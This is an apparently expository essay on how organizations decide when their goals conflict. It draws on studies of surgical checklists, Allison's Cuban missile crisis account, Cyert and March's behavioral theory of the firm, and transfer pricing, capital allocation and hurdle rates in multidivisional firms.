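Surgery offers a larger test of whether a written procedure can improve a team's work. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported results from eight hospitals in eight countries that adopted a 19-item World Health Organization checklist. The team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Its members confirm who the patient is and where to cut, check for allergies, introduce themselves by name and count the sponges. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications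 fell from 11% to 7%.

These effects are very large for a sheet of paper, and the study compared each hospital only with its own earlier results. Staff knew that researchers were watching, and other things may have improved at the same time.

In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues published a much less encouraging study from Ontario, Canada. They compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after the hospitals adopted surgical checklists. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The study was large enough to rule out anything close to the halving of deaths that Haynes and colleagues had found, though a reduction of about 10% remained possible.

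The Ontario hospitals reported that their teams used the checklist in nearly every operation. The surgeon Lucian Leape responded that ticking boxes doesn't prevent complications, and that patients benefit only if the team does what the list calls for. The original study offers some support for this. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety measures, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%, so teams still often skipped at least one.

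Leape's explanation could become an excuse if supporters credit every success to the checklist and blame every failure on poor adoption. A randomized trial by Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) is harder to explain away. They introduced the checklist to surgical units at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. But staff also received training, so the trial shows that the whole package worked and can't isolate the checklist's effect. Together, the studies suggest that the benefit depends mostly on how well staff adopt the checklist. Pentland and Feldman had made the general point in 2008, in an article subtitled "on the folly of designing artifacts, while hoping for patterns of action". A checklist probably also helps less where teams already do what is on it.

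A checklist can also guard against mistakes that come from a team's skill. Experienced teams are fast because each person prepares for the next step before it arrives, as practised card players ready their next card. Cohen notes that highly practised surgical teams have had to introduce safeguards against operating on the wrong side of the patient. A pause before the first cut interrupts a routine that would otherwise continue.

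### Missiles in plain sight

*Essence of Decision* (1971), political scientist Graham Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis, gives the best-known account of procedures going wrong. In 1962, the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba. Its soldiers then built the launch sites in the open, in the same layout they used at home, and American spy planes photographed them. A single decision maker who wanted secrecy would have hidden the sites as carefully as the shipments.

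Allison explained the Soviet failure to camouflage missile sites in Cuba with his organizational process model, which treats a government's actions as the output of large organizations that follow standard procedures. Leaders can start or stop a procedure, but they cannot quickly rewrite it. The units that built the sites had never needed camouflage in the Soviet Union, so they had no routine for it. Cohen retells a story from Allison's book about soldiers who were told to land at Havana in civilian clothes to avoid detection. They wore the clothes, but they formed neat ranks on the dock and marched away.

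Later Soviet accounts suggest another reason the missile sites were visible. Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, who had led a mission to inspect Cuba, came back convinced that palm trees would hide the missiles. If his superiors relied on his judgment, the sites were visible at least partly because he was wrong, and a single decision maker who believed him might have made the same mistake.

Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond criticized Allison's theory itself in 1992. They pointed out that simple rules can combine to produce complicated behaviour, as they do in a chess program, so Allison was wrong to infer that organizations with simple procedures must behave simply and predictably. They also thought he had emphasized how routines constrain an organization and neglected what routines make possible, which had been half of the Carnegie school's argument. David Welch reviewed the historical evidence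 the same year and found little support for the claim that routines tightly limit what leaders can do.

An example of Bendor and Hammond's point comes from the crisis itself. The organizations that failed to hide the launch sites had also moved about 40,000 troops across the Atlantic, and American intelligence thought there were only about 10,000.

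## How do firms act when their goals conflict and the conflict is never settled?

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, Cyert and March argued that a firm acts without first settling on one objective. Its members go on disagreeing, and this works because they rarely have to face all their disagreements at once. A forecasting routine, for example, works as a truce between the sales manager and the finance manager only as long as both leave it alone.

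### A coalition with targets

Cyert and March described the firm as a coalition whose members include managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers. Each member stays as long as the firm offers them more than they give up by taking part. Simon had already worked out a formal version of this idea, which requires only that there is some surplus, however small. Textbook economics assigns the surplus to the owners, but Simon left open who gets it, so workers and owners can bargain over it.

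Bargains over a firm's goals are never complete. Managers may all support "good service" because nobody has said what it will cost. *Content and process* (2023), a review of research on conflict in organizations, gives two reasons why such disputes stay open: no contract can cover every future situation, and people who attend to different parts of a business keep making different demands on it.

The bargaining produces a list of targets. Machlup (1967), in *Theories of the Firm*, summarized Cyert and March's list as production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. Each goal has its own aspiration level, like the house seller's minimum price. A firm might accept any plan for which

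profit ≥ $1.1 million a quarter and market share ≥ 22%

A plan that earns $1.3 million with a 22% market share meets both targets, and so does one that earns $1.1 million with a 26% share. The firm can't use the targets to rank these plans because they don't specify how much profit a point of market share is worth, so it will probably take whichever plan somebody proposes first. Two divisions with identical targets could choose differently, which would put the firm in the same position as the company with plants A and B.

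### Acting without agreeing

Cyert and March called acting on conflicting goals without reconciling them quasi-resolution of conflict. It relies partly on what they called local rationality, where each department solves its own part of the problem and ignores the rest. Simon had seen a case of this in Milwaukee in the mid-1930s, where the school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the objectives, and neither seemed to be trying to expand at the other's expense, but they kept arguing about how to divide spending between maintenance and play supervisors.

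Simon's economics books suggested shifting money until the last dollar did equal good in both uses. The administrators could not do this, because nobody could measure the good that either kind of spending did. They also had different ideas of what a playground was. The public works administrator thought of it as a green space in a grey city, while the recreation administrator thought of it as a place for children to play with adult guidance.

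Departments that each solve their own problem will rarely produce the best overall plan, but they may produce an acceptable one if the targets are modest. Cyert and March therefore thought that firms use acceptable-level decision rules, under which a plan is acceptable if it meets every target. The lower the targets, the more plans pass, and the less closely the departments' decisions have to fit together.

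When a firm cannot meet all its targets, it often deals with them one at a time, which Cyert and March called sequential attention. For example, customers complain about late deliveries, so the factory interrupts its long production runs to fill urgent orders. Then costs rise, and the factory returns to long runs. No one ever decides how much extra cost is worth bearing to deliver a day sooner.

Organizational slack makes it easier for firms to act while their goals conflict. Slack consists of resources beyond what is needed to keep members contributing, such as wages above the minimum workers would accept or prices below the maximum customers would pay. Suppose a firm takes in $100 million a year and needs $92 million to keep all its members contributing. If revenue falls by $5 million, it can cut the extras without giving anyone a reason to leave. Spare stock, which an accountant might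 reasonably call waste, also helps, because a sales department and a factory don't need to agree on a forecast when the warehouse between them is full.

### Search and moving targets

Cyert and March thought that firms look for new options mainly when they miss a target, and called this problemistic search. Managers start close to the symptom, so if sales fall, they first look at the sales department and at small changes to what it already does. If that fails, they look further away, often at departments too weak to defend their budgets. They stop when they meet the target again, even if they would have found a much better option next.

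The targets also move. Cyert and March had each new target depend on the old one, the firm's own results and the results of comparable firms:

Aₜ = aAₜ₋₁ + bPₜ₋₁ + cRₜ₋₁, with a + b + c = 1

Here A is the target, P is the firm's own performance and R is that of its rivals. Suppose a firm aims for a 10% return but earns 8%, while its rivals earn 6%. If the weights on A, P and R are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its next target is 5 + 2.4 + 1.2 = 8.6%. If nobody's results change, the target after that is 7.9%. The firm's 8% return now exceeds its target, so it has no reason to search.

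Simon suggested that choosing with adjustable aspirations might, in the long run, be equivalent to choosing optimally once search costs are included. That is possible, but the firm in this example stops searching because its rivals are doing badly, regardless of what further search would cost or might find.

Cyert and March built attention, search and slack into a computer model of two competing firms. *Historical Roots of the A Behavioral Theory of the Firm Model* describes it as arguably the first computational model to put organizational concepts into a substantial theory. *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* compared an extended version with eight general facts from research on industries with few sellers. The results agreed with five and partly with two others. This is a respectable result, but such general facts are a weak test because quite different decision rules can often produce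 them, as Becker showed with demand curves.

### Predicting prices to the cent

The book's most precise test concerned one department of a large department store. In the chapter "A Specific Price and Output Model", Cyert, March and their coauthor C. G. Moore wrote down the rules that the department's buyer used to set prices. With some exceptions left out, such as a higher mark-up on imports, the rules were:

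1. For a standard item, divide the wholesale cost by 0.6 and move to the nearest price ending in 95 cents.
2. For an item that competitors don't stock, work out the standard price and take the next higher one on the store's list.
3. For a sale, look up the sale price in a table. If the regular price isn't there, take off at least 15% for items up to $3 and at least a sixth for dearer ones.
4. If an item doesn't sell, reduce its price by a third and go down to the nearest price ending in 85 cents.

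An item that cost $4.75 comes to $7.92 under the first rule, so the buyer would charge $7.95. In a sale, it would sell for at most about $6.60. If it didn't sell, a one-third reduction would give $5.30, and the buyer would mark it down to $4.85.

The researchers put these rules into a computer program and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real price to the cent. The program got 188 of 197 regular prices right, 56 of 58 sale prices and 140 of 159 markdowns, or 93% overall. This is less impressive than it sounds, because regular prices came from a short list with gaps of a dollar or more, so a roughly correct prediction was often exactly right. Still, the program predicted prices far better than economists could with a demand curve.

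The test shows that a buyer followed rules. It says little about conflict, because one person set the prices, and it leaves open where the 40% mark-up came from. If the wholesale cost is the only cost that varies with sales, a seller maximizes profit when

(price − cost) / price = 1 / elasticity

where elasticity is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. A 40% mark-up is therefore the most profitable one if the elasticity is 2.5. The buyer may have learned a good number from experience without ever hearing of elasticity, though it would be a coincidence if the same number were best for every standard item.

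Markdowns have a similar explanation. *Retail Pricing and Clearance Sales* (Lazear, 1984) models a seller who doesn't know what customers will pay for a new product. The seller does best to start with a high price, at the risk of not selling, and lower it the longer the item goes unsold. How fast to lower it depends partly on how many customers are only window-shopping. A rule of taking off a third could be a rough version of this policy. So the department store's success is evidence against the idea that buyers calculate optimal prices, but their prices may still be close to optimal.

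### Paying to go back to the old price

Sequential attention can cost a firm money. Suppose the firm with the two targets above pays $6 to make each unit, in a market that buys 1.5 million units a quarter. At a price of $10, it sells 300,000 units, for a profit of $1.2 million and a 20% share. The share is below target, so the firm cuts the price to $9. It then sells 350,000 units and its share rises to about 23%, but its profit falls to $1.05 million. The profit is now below target, so the firm raises the price again.

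If each price change costs $50,000 in new labels, catalogues and staff time, the firm ends up where it began and $100,000 poorer, not counting the profit it gave up while the price was $9. It still misses its market share target, so it may well repeat both changes. Nobody was looking for a price that would meet both targets. If sales change linearly with price, $9.40 would have done so, with 330,000 units sold, a 22% share and a profit of $1.122 million.

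Whether this is incoherent depends on what changed between the two decisions. If costs, demand and competitors stayed the same, and the firm knew what would happen at each price, it preferred $9 to $10 and later reversed that preference. Like the job candidate in the dean's office, it paid for both swaps. But if a competitor cut its price in spring and closed down in summer, a sole owner with one stable objective might have made the same two changes. An owner might also cut the price once to see how customers react. The $100,000 would then be the cost of an experiment, though repeating it every year would be harder to defend.

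To stop going back and forth, the sales and finance managers would have to agree on how much profit a point of market share is worth, and the argument could take months and damage other agreements. If the price changes only twice in ten years, leaving the question alone may do less harm. The market-share target may also drift down to 20% before anyone raises the question.

Machlup doubted that conflicts like this matter much for the theory of prices. Suppose the government raises tariffs on competing imports, so demand for a firm's product increases. One vice president wants to raise the price and keep output the same, while another wants to raise output and keep the price the same. Whatever compromise they reach will probably go in the direction that profit maximization predicts. Machlup compared this to predicting that fog will slow traffic, which does not require knowing what any particular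 driver will do.

This is a good defence of using the maximizing firm to predict how an industry with many sellers will respond to a change. Machlup accepted that the model works less well when there are few sellers. But the defence does not show that any particular firm is coherent, because a firm that moves its price back and forth for no good reason could still raise it when tariffs go up.

### Which goal comes first?

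Henrich Greve tested sequential attention in 2008 with data on Norwegian insurance companies, which had goals for both profit and size. He found that falling short of their size goals led companies to grow mainly when their profits were satisfactory, as expected if they deal with profit first.

A company with two goals can turn to the second once it has met the first, but the theory doesn't predict which goal it will turn to next when it has three. Hu (2012), in *A Behavioral Perspective on Attention Allocation Among Multiple Goals*, studied this problem using data on the fuel efficiency, safety and reliability of cars sold in the United States from 1980 to 2009. Hu used several statistical methods to examine how results on one goal affected later changes in the others. The shifts of attention were complex and depended on context and on how the goals were correlated. Hu concluded that the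 theory needed substantial changes.

Part of the difficulty is that one design decision can affect several goals. A heavier body may protect passengers better but use more fuel. This also makes it risky to infer a firm's attention from its cars, since a model can become safer as a side effect of a change its engineers made for another purpose. Managers' statements are more direct evidence, though anecdotal. After Toyota's recalls, its safety manager Seigo Kuzumaki told *Automotive News* in 2010 that the company was moving engineers to safety work, which might slow the development of some products.

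*Content and process* describes a 2019 study by Vibha Gaba and Greve of airlines' decisions about changing their fleets. Airlines responded more strongly to poor safety when their profits were low, even though replacing aircraft models with poor safety records costs money. Gaba and Greve argue that managers who miss several targets start to worry about survival and give priority to whatever threatens it most, and an unprofitable airline might not survive a crash.

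This fits Greve's earlier result better than it first appears, because an insurer with low profits can survive being small and so can postpone growth. But the theory is harder to test if researchers decide which goal was essential for a firm's survival only after seeing what it did. The theory would be more convincing if they ranked the threats to a firm before looking at its decisions.

Other firms respond to two failures by doing less. The same review describes a corporate governance study by Timothy Rowley and colleagues of firms that had to attend to both their profits and their position in a public rating. The firms that did badly on both were the least likely to adopt the practices that the rating rewarded, presumably because profit came first. Pino Audia and Sebastien Brion found that when two measures of performance disagree, people tend to concentrate on the one that makes them look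 good. They then see less need to change anything, whereas problemistic search assumes that they admit there is a problem.

### Too many goals

Adding goals makes it harder to improve on all of them, even if nobody argues. Suppose any small change is equally likely to help or hurt each goal, independently of the others. With two goals, it will help both a quarter of the time, but with ten goals, it will help all of them only about once in 1,000 tries. A manager who insists on progress on all ten will therefore reject nearly every proposal.

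In a simulation Sendil Ethiraj and Daniel Levinthal published in 2009, employees given many weakly related performance measures soon could not find changes that improved all of them, so performance stopped improving. The problem was worse when the parts of the work depended more on each other. As remedies, they examined ignoring some of the goals, giving different goals to different employees, and changing the goals over time. The second remedy resembles local rationality and the third resembles sequential attention, so a firm may be able to improve only because it leaves its goals unreconciled.

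Tomasz Obloj and Metin Sengul found some support for this among French manufacturers in 2020. As *Content and process* reports, the more goals a firm pursued, the less likely it was to improve on any one of them. This held for market share, costs and exports, but not for revenue or profit margins, which may depend less on a firm's other goals. The comparison can't fully show that extra goals cause poor results, because firms in trouble may also adopt more goals.

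The review also argues that researchers should study conflict as usually latent and changing over time. Since the 1990s, psychologists have mostly studied how much people in groups clash over tasks, relationships or procedures, often in groups that share a goal. A survey of such clashes could miss most of what interested Cyert and March. If slack and separate departments keep the conflict from surfacing, two managers may want incompatible things for years without arguing.

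### The garbage can

In Cyert and March's account, managers know what they want. Michael Cohen, March and Johan Olsen went further in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972), which deals with organizations whose members have unclear preferences, don't understand how their methods work, and drift in and out of decisions. They called these "organized anarchies" and had universities particularly in mind. In their model, a meeting about a new building is a garbage can into which people throw their own problems and favourite solutions, so the result depends on who turns up. One professor may bring up parking, while another may push for a computer they have wanted for years.

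They simulated such an organization with 10 decision makers, 10 choices and 20 problems over 20 periods. People spend energy on a choice, and every problem attached to it increases the energy needed to decide. They can put in enough energy to solve the problems, decide quickly before any problem attaches, or wait until the problems have moved to another choice. In most versions of the simulation, solving the problems was not the most common way to decide. A university might approve its new building as soon as the parking dispute moves to another committee, where it remains unsolved.

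An observer would probably fail to find a stable ranking of outcomes behind such decisions. This is the extreme case of an organization whose choices depend on who came to the meeting, because none of the devices that keep an ordinary firm in order are working. Departments can't pursue their own goals separately if nobody knows what the goals are, and a target can't trigger search if nobody set one.

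In 2001, Jonathan Bendor, Terry Moe and Kenneth Shotts argued that the simulation did not match the theory it was meant to represent. The theory describes solutions as a separate stream flowing through the organization, but the simulation has only a number that scales the energy people have available. In the simulation's basic version, the decision makers also all follow the same rule for choosing where to go, so they move from choice to choice together, which is more orderly than the anarchy the theory describes. The critics wanted a theory that started from what individuals want and can do.

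Olsen replied that his critics were judging a broad set of ideas by one early simulation and a narrow view of what a theory should look like. He had a point, since people who have sat on university committees tend to recognize the description whether or not the program captures it. But their recognition is weak evidence for the theory, and the criticism of the program is still valid. Without a model that works as described, it is hard to say what the garbage can theory predicts, or how to distinguish an organized anarchy from a firm that has many goals and attends to them one at a time.

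## Can budgets and internal prices make divisions trade off consistently?

When a firm's divisions have separate targets for profit and market share, they lack a common rate for trading one off against the other. Head office can provide one either by comparing the divisions itself and giving each a budget, or by charging them all the same price for a scarce resource and letting their managers decide how much to use.

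Suppose a company has $100 million to divide between two divisions. Division A earns 20√x million dollars if it gets x million, and division B earns 10√y million if it gets y million. Returns diminish in both, since each extra million earns less than the one before. An even split earns

20√50 + 10√50 ≈ 212.1

but the last million earns about $1.41 million in A and only $0.71 million in B, so the company should move money from B to A. It should stop when a little more money would earn the same in both divisions, which happens when

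10/√x = 5/√y

This makes x four times as large as y, so A should get $80 million and B $20 million. Together they earn about $223.6 million.

At that point, another million would earn about $1.12 million in either division. Economists call this return of $1.12 per dollar the shadow price of the money, the value of one more unit of a scarce resource when the firm allocates it optimally. Suppose head office charges both divisions $1.12 for every dollar they use, and each manager wants to maximize earnings minus this charge. A's manager will ask for money until the last dollar earns only $1.12, which happens at $80 million, and B's manager will stop at $20 million for the same reason. Neither needs to know anything about the other division. Since every manager stops when the last dollar earns only the price charged, the method works just as well with fifty divisions. The company with two plants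 could use it for safety by telling both managers to buy any measure that prevents an injury for less than $300,000.

Head office can find the right price by trial and error. At a price of 1, A asks for $100 million and B for $25 million, which is more than the $100 million available. At 1.25, they ask for $64 million and $16 million, which leaves $20 million unused. Head office now knows that the right price is between 1 and 1.25, without having asked how either division makes its money.

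Mistakes in the price can be expensive, though. If the price is 10% too low, these two divisions will overspend by about 23%. With budgets, head office at least controls the total. Taggart points out in *Capital Allocation in Multidivision Firms* that firms commonly ration capital to their divisions even when the firm as a whole can raise as much as it wants. He explains this with the economist Martin Weitzman's theory comparing control of prices with control of quantities. Rationing is better when managers don't see how their investments affect the rest of the firm, while a price is better when they know important things that head office doesn't.

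### What one division should charge another

Divisions also buy each other's products, at a price called the transfer price. For a given amount of trade, this price only moves profit from one division to another, but it can affect how much they trade, and so how much the company earns. Hirshleifer (1956), in *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing*, gave the standard rule. If the product has a competitive outside market, the divisions should use the market price. Otherwise they should use the seller's marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit.

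Suppose a company's engine division can make another engine for $600, and its boat division has a customer whose order would leave $900 for the engine after all other costs. If the engine division adds overheads and a profit margin and charges $1,000, the boat division will turn the order down, and the company will miss out on $300. At $600, the boat division will accept the order. But if the engine factory is at full capacity and outside boat builders pay $1,000 for the same engine, the company should sell the engine to one of them, and the right internal price becomes $1,000. In both cases, the right price is whatever the company gives up by putting the engine in its own boat.

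At the $600 price this rule sets, the engine division recovers none of the cost of its building and looks unprofitable, so its manager would like to persuade head office that engines cost more to make. Head office usually can't check, because it doesn't know the marginal cost of each product. Transfer prices also affect taxes. Stanford GSB's *Use Weighted Averages to Determine Transfer Pricing* gives the example of Ford shipping German-built engines to Mexico, where corporate taxes are lower. A low transfer price moves taxable profit to Mexico but also makes the German managers look worse, which matters if their bonuses depend on profit.

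### Exchanging prices and plans

Divisions usually share many resources at once, such as machines, warehouses and skilled staff, and finding all the prices by trial and error could take forever. In 1960, the mathematicians George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe published a systematic way to do it, now called Dantzig-Wolfe decomposition. It applies to linear problems, in which every hour of machine time earns a division the same amount until it reaches some limit. Although they designed it for computation, it also describes a possible conversation between head office and its divisions:

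1. Head office announces a price for each shared resource.
2. Each division finds the plan that earns it the most after paying these prices. It reports only what the plan would earn and how much of each shared resource it would use.
3. Head office works out the best combination of all the plans it has received so far, and calculates the shadow prices that go with it.
4. It announces these as the new prices, and the process repeats until no division can offer a plan that improves the combination.

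Suppose two workshops share 100 hours of machine time. The first earns $3 an hour and can use up to 80 hours, while the second earns $2 an hour and can use up to 60. If the time is free at first, they ask for 140 hours in total. The best combination is all of the first workshop's plan and a third of the second's, which earns $280. An extra hour would go to the second workshop and earn $2, so the shadow price is $2 an hour. At that price neither workshop can propose a better plan, and the process ends. Larger problems can take many rounds, but the method always reaches the best plan eventually.

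But the final price alone is not enough to carry out the plan. The second workshop makes no profit after paying $2 an hour, whether it uses 20 hours, 60 or none, so head office has to tell it to use 20. The first example needed no such instruction because diminishing returns gave each manager one best amount at any price. With Dantzig and Wolfe's method, head office doesn't have to learn the details of each division's work, but it sometimes has to make the final decision itself.

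### When prices mislead

Increasing returns cause worse trouble. Suppose two divisions each earn $x²/50 million from a budget of $x million, perhaps because large factories are much cheaper to run per unit than small ones. If they split $100 million equally, the last million earns about $2 million in each, so their exchange rates are equal. But an equal split is the worst way to spend the whole budget, because it earns $100 million in total, while giving everything to either division would earn $200 million. Changing the price doesn't help, because both divisions want all $100 million at any price below 2 and nothing at any price above 2. Someone at head office has to compare the whole plans and pick one.

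A price also fails when one division's spending affects another's results. If better phones help the same company sell headphones, a phone manager who gets no credit for the headphones will spend too little. Head office could subsidize the phones, but it would first have to find out how many extra headphones they sell, and the price was supposed to make collecting that kind of detail unnecessary. Hirshleifer's marginal-cost rule has the same weakness, since it assumes that neither division's activities change the other's costs or take away its customers.

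Managers may also lie about what they can earn. Suppose head office hands out free budgets based on managers' forecasts, and B's manager claims that his division can earn 20√y, as much as A. Head office then splits the money evenly. B earns $70.7 million instead of $44.7 million, but the company earns about $11.5 million less overall.

Charging the shadow price removes B's reason to exaggerate, but it gives A a reason to understate what it can earn. If A's manager claims that her division can earn only 10√x, head office again divides the money evenly and calculates a price of only 0.71. A then has $106.1 million left after paying for its capital, compared with $89.4 million if she tells the truth. The company loses the same $11.5 million as before. One manager among hundreds could hardly change the price, but many companies have only a handful of divisions. Theodore Groves showed in 1973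 that a firm can make honesty each manager's best choice by tying pay in a particular way to the results of the whole firm. But managers can defeat the scheme by agreeing to lie together, and they may resent pay that depends on divisions they don't run.

### How companies came to have divisions

The business historian Alfred Chandler described in *Strategy and Structure* (1962) how DuPont and General Motors arrived at similar structures from opposite directions. DuPont made explosives, and around the First World War it expanded into products such as paint, dyes and plastics, but it still had one department that manufactured everything and another that sold everything. Selling paint to shops is very different from selling dynamite to mines, and nobody below the top of the company was responsible for whether paint made money. DuPont lost money on paint while smaller specialists did well. Its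 leaders at first rejected a proposal to create a division for each product group, but accepted it after heavy losses in 1921.

General Motors already had divisions, but head office barely controlled them. Its founder, William Durant, had bought makers of cars and parts and mostly let them run themselves. In 1920 the divisions kept buying materials after head office had told them to cut back. Car sales then collapsed, leaving General Motors with enormous inventories and very little cash. Pierre du Pont, whose family's company owned a large share of General Motors, replaced Durant as president and adopted a plan by Alfred Sloan. Division managers would still run their own businesses, but head office would decide how much capital they got and compare their results using a common accounting system.

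This arrangement is the multidivisional firm, or M-form. Both companies compared divisions by their return on investment, which Donaldson Brown, an executive who moved from DuPont to General Motors, broke down as

profit / capital = (profit / sales) × (sales / capital)

The formula helps head office see whether a weak division has thin margins or too much capital tied up in stock. But return on investment is an average, while the exchange-rate test depends on the return on the last dollar invested. Suppose capital costs 10%. The manager of a division that earns 20% may turn down a project that would earn 15%, because it would lower her average. The manager of a division that earns 8% may accept a project that would earn 9%, because it would raise his. Both decisions would leave the company worse off, even though it judges both managers by the same measure.

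### Did the M-form make firms more consistent?

The economist Oliver Williamson thought so. In *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975), he argued that large multidivisional (M-form) companies act more like profit maximizers than companies with one department for each function. In the older structure, the heads of sales and production also set policy for the whole firm, and each argues for their own department. In an M-form, the people who set policy don't run any division, so they can audit all of them and move capital to where it earns the most. Unlike outside investors, they can see internal records and dismiss a manager without first buying the company. Williamson expected this to make managers less likely to pursue divisional goals at the expense of profit.

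In 1978, Henry Armour and David Teece tested his hypothesis on 28 American oil companies. The M-form appeared to raise the return on shareholders' equity by about two percentage points between 1955 and 1968. It made no detectable difference between 1969 and 1973, in their view because most of the companies that stood to gain had already adopted it.

That explanation is plausible, but the early gap would also have appeared, and might have faded, if the better-run companies had been the first to reorganize. The sample is small and covers one industry. The test measured profit, not how the companies divided their capital, and an M-form company could earn more by cutting waste inside each division while still giving capital to the wrong ones.

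General Motors itself does not fit Williamson's theory neatly. The sociologist Robert Freeland, who studied the company's records, found that for long periods its division heads helped set company policy, which Williamson warned against. Freeland argued that their involvement often helped, because managers who had a say in a plan were more willing to carry it out.

### Do the best divisions get the money?

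In 1997, Jeremy Stein modelled head office as an internal capital market that decides which divisions get to invest. A head office with limited funds can take money from a good project and give it to a better one, which is called winner-picking. A bank that lends to each project separately cannot do this. Stein also showed that winner-picking may work better when the projects are alike, because an executive who is too optimistic about oil will overrate every oil project but may still rank them correctly. But Brusco and Panunzi argue in *Reallocation of Corporate Resources and Managerial Incentives in Internal Capital Markets* that managers who value the funds they control have less reason to work for profits that head office may give to someone else.

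Rajan, Servaes and Zingales (2000) were much more pessimistic in *The Cost of Diversity*. In their model, head office has limited power over its divisions, and money flows towards the least efficient ones, especially when the divisions' opportunities differ a lot. They found this pattern in diversified American firms between 1979 and 1993. Firms that misallocated more traded at a larger discount on the stock market.

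This finding depends on knowing how good each division's opportunities are. Researchers usually measure opportunities with Tobin's q, which compares a business's market value with the value of its assets. A division has no share price, so they give it the typical q of independent companies in its industry. But a conglomerate's plastics division may have different prospects from an independent plastics maker. In 2001, Toni Whited found that the evidence of misallocation disappeared once she corrected for errors in q. In 2004, Judith Chevalier found much the same investment patterns in pairs of companies before they merged, when no shared head office could have caused them.

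Head offices look better when divisions' opportunities are measured by productivity. *The WACC Fallacy* (Krüger, Landier and Thesmar, 2011) reports that Vojislav Maksimovic and Gordon Phillips found in 2002 that investment within conglomerates followed differences in productivity, as it should. *A q Theory of Internal Capital Markets* (Dai, Giroud and colleagues, 2024) shows that a firm that finds it expensive to raise money from outside should also consider how risky each division is, and so may be right to limit investment in a productive one. The claim that conglomerates generally subsidize their worst divisions therefore looks doubtful, even if some do.

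*Corporate Capital Allocation* (Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo, 2011) proposes that companies subsidize weak divisions because executives tend to spread money evenly, a simpler explanation than office politics. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) had already reported laboratory evidence that people lean towards equal shares when they divide something scarce among a fixed set of options, so the result depends on how someone has grouped the options.

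A company's organization chart determines how its projects are grouped. Suppose head office splits division B into two units without changing any of its projects, then gives each of the three units a third of the money. Division A's share falls from $50 million to $33 million, and total earnings fall from $212.1 million to about $197.1 million.

Splitting money evenly among businesses might be defensible if the weak ones used it to recover. Bardolet, Lovallo and Rumelt (2010) looked for such recoveries in American companies in *The hand of corporate management in capital allocations*. Among businesses that needed cash, multi-business firms invested more heavily in the less profitable ones. They found no evidence that the heavier investment made those businesses more likely to become profitable later.

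### The same hurdle rate for every project

Most large firms use a hurdle rate, the minimum expected return they require, to decide on investments. They also use it as a discount rate to work out what future income is worth today. An income of $1 million a year forever is worth $10 million at 10% and $12.5 million at 8%. Most firms use a single rate for the whole company.

Investors want a higher return on riskier projects, so money for a safe project and money for a risky one are in effect two different resources, and the firm should charge more for the second. Charging one rate for both therefore misapplies the theory of shadow prices, although it looks like what the theory recommends. Krüger and colleagues call this mistake the WACC fallacy, after the weighted average cost of capital, the average return that a firm's lenders and shareholders require.

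They tested for it in American conglomerates between 1987 and 2007. They measured a division's risk by its industry's beta, which is how strongly the value of the industry's businesses moves with the stock market. If a company uses its main business's discount rate for every division, its riskier divisions should invest too much and its safer ones too little. The data fit this prediction. A division whose proper rate was about 1.4 percentage points above that of the main business invested an extra 0.6% of its assets each year, roughly a tenth of average investment. The effect was twice as large in fast-growing industries as in slow-growing ones, as expected, because a wrong discount rate distorts a project's estimated value more when more of the income lies far in the future.

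The effect was weaker where mistakes would cost more, such as when the division was large compared with the main business or the chief executive owned a large stake. Managers may therefore stick to one rate to save effort and abandon it when the effort is worthwhile, as bounded rationality would suggest. A taste for gambling may also explain part of the overinvestment. In *Conglomerate Investment, Skewness, and the CEO Long-Shot Bias*, Schneider and Spalt (2016) found that conglomerates invest more than comparable independent firms in divisions that offer a small chance of a very large return.

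Acquisitions give an idea of the cost. When a company bought a business in a riskier industry than its own, the buyer's share price did worse on the announcement, by about 0.8% of the buyer's value, or $16 million per deal. This suggests investors thought the buyer had overpaid, though they could have had other reasons to dislike such deals.

This is good evidence that many firms fail to maximize their market value, but it isn't quite evidence that they are incoherent. A company that ignores risk and ranks every project by expected return still has a stable ranking. It would pass the exchange-rate test, though its shareholders would have chosen a different rate.

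Hurdle rates are also puzzlingly high. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, collected the rates that managers mentioned in conference calls with investors between 2002 and 2021. The average hurdle rate was 15.7%, while the firms' average estimate of their cost of capital was 8.4%. The software company Intuit, for example, said in 2014 that its cost of capital was 9 or 9.5% and that it required a return of 15%.

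Part of this gap comes from bookkeeping. Many firms leave some head office costs out of their project forecasts and raise the hurdle rate to make up for it. The average rate was 11.5% among firms that Gormsen and Huber were sure had counted all their overheads. Raising the rate is a crude way to charge for overheads, because a pipeline that needs a lot of capital but little attention from head office pays a large surcharge, while a shop with the opposite needs pays almost nothing.

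A gap of about three points remains, so firms seem to turn down projects that would earn more than their investors require. They could still be consistent across divisions if every division faced the same high rate. Consistency over time is harder to defend. Gormsen and Huber found that when a firm's estimate of its cost of capital changed, its hurdle rate did not, on average, respond within two years. After three or four years, the hurdle rate had moved by about a quarter of a point for each point of change, and it took more than ten years to catch up almost fully. A firm can therefore reject a project when capital is cheap after accepting a similar one when capital was expensive.

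Many managers defended stable rates as a way to stop themselves or their colleagues from building empires. That may be a good reason to accept some inconsistency. But since 2002 the gap had widened at firms with more market power and not much at firms that faced strong competition, so the practice may persist partly because some firms can afford it. The data come mostly from large companies, and only about 1% of the calls mentioned a hurdle rate.

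### The price of a year of life

Governments face a larger version of the two-plant problem, because many agencies spend money, or make others spend it, to prevent deaths. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected estimates of the net cost per year of life saved for 587 measures in the United States, from vaccinations to limits on benzene. Some measures saved more money than they cost. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

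Tammy Tengs and John Graham then used national data on 185 measures to calculate that the same spending, allocated differently, could save 60,200 more lives a year. In a later summary for NCPA, a think tank, Tengs estimated that current spending of $21.4 billion a year saved 592,000 years of life and that the best use of the same money would save 1,230,000.

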